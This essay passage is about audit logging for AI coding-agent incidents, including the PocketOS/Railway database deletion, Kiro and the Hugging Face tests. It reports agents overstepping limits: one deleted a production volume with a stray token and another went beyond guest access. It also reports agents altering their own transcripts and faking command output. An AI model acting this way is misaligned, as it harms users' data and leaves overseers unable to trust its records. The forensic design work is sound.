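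Two of their distinctions are just as useful for accidents. One is between the autonomy an agent's design allows and the autonomy it had when the incident happened, and the other is between the tools it could use and those it did use. Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation by default describes its design, but the dispute is about whether Kiro asked on that day in December.

Their list includes the authentication tokens used for each tool call. Logging the tokens themselves could do harm, because the log would be another place for an agent to find a working one. Logging a fingerprint instead, a short code computed from the token, would let an investigator match two uses of the token without being able to use it.

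### The missing record in each case

In the table below, "withheld" means that the holder probably has the record and has not published it, whether or not anyone asked.

| Case | Disputed question | Record that would answer it | Holder | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | What had the user asked for, and why did no prompt appear? | Session transcript and approval settings | Crane, perhaps Cursor | Withheld |
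| Replit | Was the database empty before the agent ran `db:push`? | Database log with times | Replit | Withheld |
| Codex on Windows | Where did the folder links lead when the command ran? | The links' targets, saved with the command | The user's computer | Probably missing |
| Kiro | Did Kiro ask before deleting the environment? | Approval record and that day's settings | Amazon | Withheld |
| Amazon's shopping site | Had AI-assisted changes caused a trend of incidents? | Post-incident reports since summer 2025 | Amazon | Withheld |
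| Microsoft | Did an AI tool help to write the July change? | A label on the change, linked to a session | Microsoft | Unknown, perhaps missing |
| Matplotlib post | Did the operator ask for the attack? | Session transcript | The operator and a model provider | The operator's copy is editable, and the provider may have deleted its own |
| Medicare portal | Did the agent go beyond guest access? | Timed log of its requests | OpenAI, perhaps Services Australia | Withheld |
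| Hugging Face | What did agents do where they altered the transcripts? | A copy of the tool calls beyond their reach | OpenAI, if it exists | The copy that researchers saw is unreliable |
| Hugging Face | Why did the June test continue? | On-call notes and messages | OpenAI | Withheld |

Someone probably already holds six of the ten records, so better logging would do little to settle those disputes. Amazon could resolve most of the Kiro argument by publishing one approval record and the rules that applied to it. Better logging does matter for the Windows deletion, the altered transcripts and perhaps the Microsoft change, because no system made the records needed to settle them.

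### Times, identities and credentials

A timed log of tool calls shows when the harness sent each command and when the result came back. METR and Redwood's researchers had to estimate most of these times for the Hugging Face agents. Claude Code can export each call with a time and a unique number that matches an entry in the session transcript. It also numbers events in order, but the count can restart when a user resumes a session, so Anthropic advises sorting by time first. Matching this log with the platform's log requires the two computers' clocks to agree. If the platform's clock is two seconds behind, a deletion can appear to come before the command that caused it.

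A separate identity for the agent would spare investigators much of this matching. Railway offers something close to it. Abdelwahab says an AI tool can connect to a Railway server after the user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the tool may reach. The tool gets a short-lived token, and nothing stays on the disk. He says the server offers only a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue", but that can be true only of requests that go through the server. PocketOS's agent wrote its own request to the API with an old token, and a new identity system does not stop old tokens from working.

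The harness could trace a credential to its source if it kept the results of tool calls as well as the calls. When an agent opens a file that contains a token, the token appears in the result. If the same string then appears in a request to a hosting company, the harness can record which file it came from and which call read it. A log of commands alone would show that the agent used the token, but investigators would have to guess how the agent got it.

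Platforms differ in what they record about the credential. According to Railway's *Audit Logs*, each entry records the event, the time, the workspace, project and environment, details of the change, and an actor, which can be a user, Railway's staff or Railway's own system. Railway listed the same three actor types in March 2026, before the PocketOS deletion. These types don't distinguish a person at a keyboard from a program using that person's token, though exported entries also contain a "context" field whose contents the page does not explain.

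Other companies already log tokens separately from people, so this isn't a technical limit. Webflow's *Workspace audit log event types* lists one actor type for a person and another for a token, with the token's name if it has one. Lovable's *Audit logs* also attributes API requests to the access token. If Railway had done the same and Crane had named his token "custom domains", the entry would have shown a token for web addresses deleting a volume. An automatic alert could flag that kind of mismatch.

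### Approvals, versions and purposes

A useful approval record shows who or what allowed the command, under which rule, what text the person saw, and how long they took to respond. Claude Code's optional traces, which follow one request through all its steps, include the time a tool call spent waiting for a permission decision. If somebody approved a 40-line command in half a second, they almost certainly hadn't read it. A long wait proves less, since the user may have been away from the computer.

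OpenAI's Codex records the approval policy and sandbox mode at the start of each session, according to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), a third-party guide. It also records whether each tool call was approved, denied or aborted. A record like this would show whether an agent such as Kiro had begun a session with permission to act alone. But Codex sends the policy only once per session, so a later change might not appear.

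Investigators who want to rerun a session need the exact model, the harness version and the full text that the model received. Claude Code has a setting that saves every request to the model in a folder, complete except for the model's earlier thinking. In the library example, the saved requests would show whether "never touch production" was still in the text at four in the afternoon, after the harness had summarised the conversation. Few operators are likely to have switched the setting on before an incident.

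A command doesn't show what the agent thought it was for. *EPISTEME* (2026) proposes a harness that refuses to run a command until the model declares what kind of action it is, and then compares the declaration with the command's effects. Under that harness, PocketOS's agent would have had to declare something like "delete a staging volume" before the deletion, which would be better evidence of its belief than an explanation it wrote afterwards. The comparison would have come too late to save the volume. The declaration would also have the same limits as a reasoning trace, because the model writes both.

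### Labels on AI-written code

The simplest label for AI-written code is a commit trailer, a line at the end of the note that a programmer or an agent attaches to a saved change. Claude Code adds a co-author trailer, which the user can remove. Agent Trace, a draft format from Cursor, records which lines of a file came from a model and which from a person, and can link those lines to the conversation that produced them.

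Anthropic offers a stronger link for organisations that turn on detailed logging. When Claude Code saves a change to a repository, the exported event for that tool call includes the change's unique ID. The event stays in the organisation's log even if someone later deletes the co-author line.

A label of either kind on Microsoft's July change could have answered the question behind the rumours, which was whether AI was involved. A missing label would have been much weaker evidence, because an engineer can copy code from a chat window without leaving one. It would show that no AI was involved only if every tool added labels and nobody could bypass them. A label also doesn't show that the AI caused the fault, since the engineer may have asked for exactly that fix, including the defect.

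### Logs the agent cannot change

The usual way to make changes to a log detectable is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody can practicably find a second text with the same one. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*-th entry and *H* the hash function, the log stores with each entry the value

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so if an agent alters entry 40, the fingerprints of that entry and every later one will no longer match.

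An agent with full control of the file could recalculate every fingerprint in the chain, so the chain is useful only if someone regularly copies the latest fingerprint to a place the agent can't reach. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that such a ledger helps when several companies need to check one another's records, but that it doesn't solve the problem of matching records to each other. Inside one company, a server for which the agent has no login would do the same job more cheaply.

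Claude Code's export can work this way because it sends events to a separate collecting service. Administrators can lock the service's address so that users can't redirect the events. But a user can still turn the event log off unless administrators lock that setting too, and an agent with the user's access might be able to do the same.

Neither a hash chain nor a remote server can detect an entry that was false when it was written. If an agent makes a command print an invented result, the harness will store it and the chain will preserve it. The best check is a record from the system the agent acted on, such as the server records that Hugging Face matched with the sandbox logs.

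### The entry that the PocketOS deletion should have left

No single party could have written a complete entry for the deletion. Cursor's harness could record the session, the model and the approval, but only Railway could tell what the volume's ID referred to. The table combines what each could have recorded. Its question numbers refer to the four questions for any incident: what was done (1), which agent did it and on whose authority (2), who could have prevented it (3), and who must repair it (4).

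| Field | Value | What is invented | Written by | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 24 April 2026, 20:42:07 UTC | The time of day | Both | 1 |
| Action | `volumeDelete` | Nothing | Both | 1 |
| Target as sent | Volume `3d2c42fb-...`, which Crane cut short | Nothing | Both | 1 |
| Target in plain words | PocketOS, production database | The wording | Railway | 1, 3 |
| Result | Accepted, with immediate effect and no undo | The wording | Railway | 1, 3 |
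| Newest backup | Offsite, 24 April, 20:00 UTC | The time | Railway | 4, in part |
| Request number | `req-58c1` | All | Both | 2 |
| Session and tool call | `session-7f19`, call 43 | All | Cursor | 2 |
| Person who began the session | `user-12`, PocketOS | All | Cursor | 2 |
| Task | "Find out why the staging login fails" | All | Cursor | 2 |
| Harness and model | Cursor 9.9, Claude Opus 4.6 | The version of Cursor | Cursor | 2, 3 |
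| Credential | Token "custom-domains", fingerprint `a91c` | The name and fingerprint | Both | 2, 3 |
| Reach of the credential | Whole account, all actions | The wording | Railway | 3 |
| Origin of the credential | `scripts/domains.env`, which call 41 read | The file's name and the number | Cursor | 2, 3 |
| Approval | None requested, under the rule "run automatically" | The rule | Cursor | 2, 3 |
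| Declared purpose | "Reset the staging volume to fix the login" | All | Cursor | 3 |
| Terms in force | Plan and version of the customer terms | All | Railway | 4, in part |

The field that describes the target in plain words addresses what Pustozerova and colleagues call the semantic gap, the distance between a low-level event and its meaning. A string of letters and digits identifies the volume exactly, but a reader can't tell from it what the volume is. Railway knew what the string referred to and could have sent back a plain description before deleting the volume, so that the description would have served as a warning as well as a record.

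The request number joins the two halves, but getting it to Railway is difficult. Claude Code can give every shell command a tracking number, but only a program that looks for the number will pass it on. PocketOS's agent used `curl`, a general program for sending web requests, which does not add the number automatically. A gateway between the agent and the internet could add it to each request, and Railway would then have to store it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns the job of keeping trails coherent to whoever runs the layer that coordinates several agents. At PocketOS, nobody ran such a layer between Cursor and Railway.

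Most of the fields help answer the first three questions. Two help with repair: the backup field shows whether Railway could restore the data, and the terms field shows which contract to read. Neither proves that Railway was obliged to do anything. The task field is probably the most valuable in the table, since it would show how far the agent had strayed from its instructions, but Crane's post describes the task only as a routine one in staging.

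### What agents record today, and for how long

Current tools can produce a good part of this entry, but mostly not unless someone changes their settings.

| Record | Content by default | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code transcript on the user's computer | The session's text, tool calls and results | 30 days |
| Claude Code event export | Nothing until someone turns it on, then events without prompts or command details | The operator's choice |
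| Codex event export | Approval policy, sandbox mode and approval decisions, without the text of prompts | The operator's choice |
| Railway audit log | Event, time, place, details of the change, and actor | 48 hours, 30 days or 18 months, depending on the plan |
| Render audit log | Time and actor, among other fields | At least 90 days, from the Pro plan upwards |

Both exports use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending records from a program to a monitoring service. The standard provides a common format but does not require anyone to turn the export on or keep the records. Anthropic divides its export into metrics, log events and traces, which are turned on separately. A company that turned on only metrics would have counts and costs, but no record of individual commands.

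Claude Code's default redaction matters most for investigations. If PocketOS had used Claude Code with the export on and all other settings at their defaults, the event for the deletion would have shown that a shell command succeeded, how long it took, and whether a rule or a person had allowed it, but not the command itself. By contrast, Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, reports that the export from Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, includes full detail once an administrator sets it up.

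A standard log for agents is at an early stage. *Agent Flight Recorder* cites a 2026 draft of one at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit a draft, and this one is a first version, so it doesn't yet indicate what vendors will do.

A 30-day log is enough when the user notices the loss at once, as Crane, Lemkin and Grigorev did. But on Railway's cheaper plans, the audit entry for a Friday afternoon deletion would disappear on Sunday afternoon, while a small company was still trying to recover its data. Intrusions can go unnoticed for much longer. Services Australia read OpenAI's email 84 days after the agent had entered its portal. A 30-day log would have expired 54 days earlier, and the 90-day minimum in Render's *Audit Logs* would have left the agency six days to find and save the entries. European rules for high-risk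 systems require logs to be kept for six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even this may be too short for an attack planted gradually.

Ezell and colleagues suggest that the company keep records for a default period and extend it once an investigation seems likely, with longer storage from the start for agents that can reach sensitive accounts. This is sensible, but the extension helps only if somebody suspects an incident before the default period ends. A platform could keep records of deletions and permission changes for a year and let everything else expire sooner, which would preserve the entries investigators are most likely to want.

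### The costs of keeping records

A complete log may contain the whole task, the model's reasoning, customers' personal data and details of credentials. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that this makes the log an attractive target. A company that keeps everything to prepare for a small incident could suffer a large one if somebody steals the log. Data protection law also generally limits companies to keeping the personal data they need.

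The usual ways to protect sensitive data in these records are to encrypt it, limit who may read it and for what purpose, and delete it on schedule. Anthropic describes one such limit for data it holds, under which each reviewer's access is recorded in a log that the reviewer cannot change. These measures reduce the risk of exposure but do not remove it. Most of the disputed questions, however, can be answered without the sensitive data. Investigators could have learned a good deal about the Kiro and PocketOS incidents from the time, the action, the approval rule and the token's fingerprint, without seeing any customer records. Claude Code's default redaction removes the command along with the personal data. A narrower filter that removed only passwords, tokens and file contents would be more useful to investigators.

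Companies also worry about trade secrets, because a full record can include the system prompt, the harness's design and details of training. Pustozerova and colleagues also describe a risk that a competitor might attack a system to force its owner to publish an incident report. They suggest that public reports use broad categories instead of narrative, with fuller versions for courts and for people who need to reproduce the incident. They cite European aviation, where reporting is compulsory, names are removed and the people who report are not punished. Confidential reporting would help regulators learn from incidents, but it would do little for an outsider such as Shambaugh, who needs to know who was responsible for his incident. Trade secrets are also a poor reason to withhold the records in most of these cases. Amazon, for example, could disclose whether Kiro had asked for permission without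 explaining how Kiro works.

The cost of storage is a weaker objection. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping the 50 petabytes that OpenAI searched for past intrusions costs about $1 million a month, roughly what the company spent on two days of searching. A single programmer's transcripts may come to a few hundred megabytes, which cost almost nothing to keep. Searching the records is the expensive part, and well-organised fields make it cheaper.

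Zero-retention contracts are a harder problem because they are meant to leave the developer with nothing to hand over. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, but say strict eligibility rules could at least keep likely abusers out. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* limits the arrangement to qualified accounts. But eligibility rules don't address incidents involving honest customers, whose agents can also delete databases.

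The customer can still keep its own copy, but nobody else could vouch for it. As a compromise, the developer could store only a fingerprint of each exchange while the customer kept the text. In a dispute, the customer could produce the text, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had changed it. The customer would have to add a random value to each exchange so that nobody could identify short messages by guessing, and the contract would have to allow the fingerprints. This would not help an outsider if the customer had deleted the text or refused to produce it.

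Filtering by field would again help with the last objection, that nobody could read such logs. Wijk and colleagues needed AI agents to work through 1,300 transcripts, and those agents made mistakes. But in Anthropic's sample of almost a million tool calls, only about 8,000 appeared irreversible. At three minutes each, one person could check those in about 400 hours, whereas the full set would take nearly 50,000. The filter would miss a harmless-looking command that erased a live database, so when investigators knew where the damage was, they would still need to work backwards from it.

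### Questions that no log can answer

To establish what an engineer would have done with the fault in the Kiro case, investigators would need comparisons across many repairs or experiments like those in which Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents. Logs of the outage can't show this because they record only what happened.

A log also can't settle what a person meant. If PocketOS's request was "get staging working again", the user and the agent's defenders could disagree about whether that allowed the agent to delete a staging volume. Pustozerova and colleagues go further and suggest that the people involved in an incident may each have a different "reality" of it. That seems too strong for the question of whether a volume disappeared, but about right for what somebody had permission to do.

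Careful storage does not make a reasoning trace complete either, and an approval record does not prove that the person understood the command.

Finally, somebody has to decide what each party ought to have done. A perfect record could prove that Railway knew its API deleted volumes immediately, that PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file, and that Anthropic's model had used the token based on a guess, but not how much care each company owed to the rental firms whose bookings disappeared.
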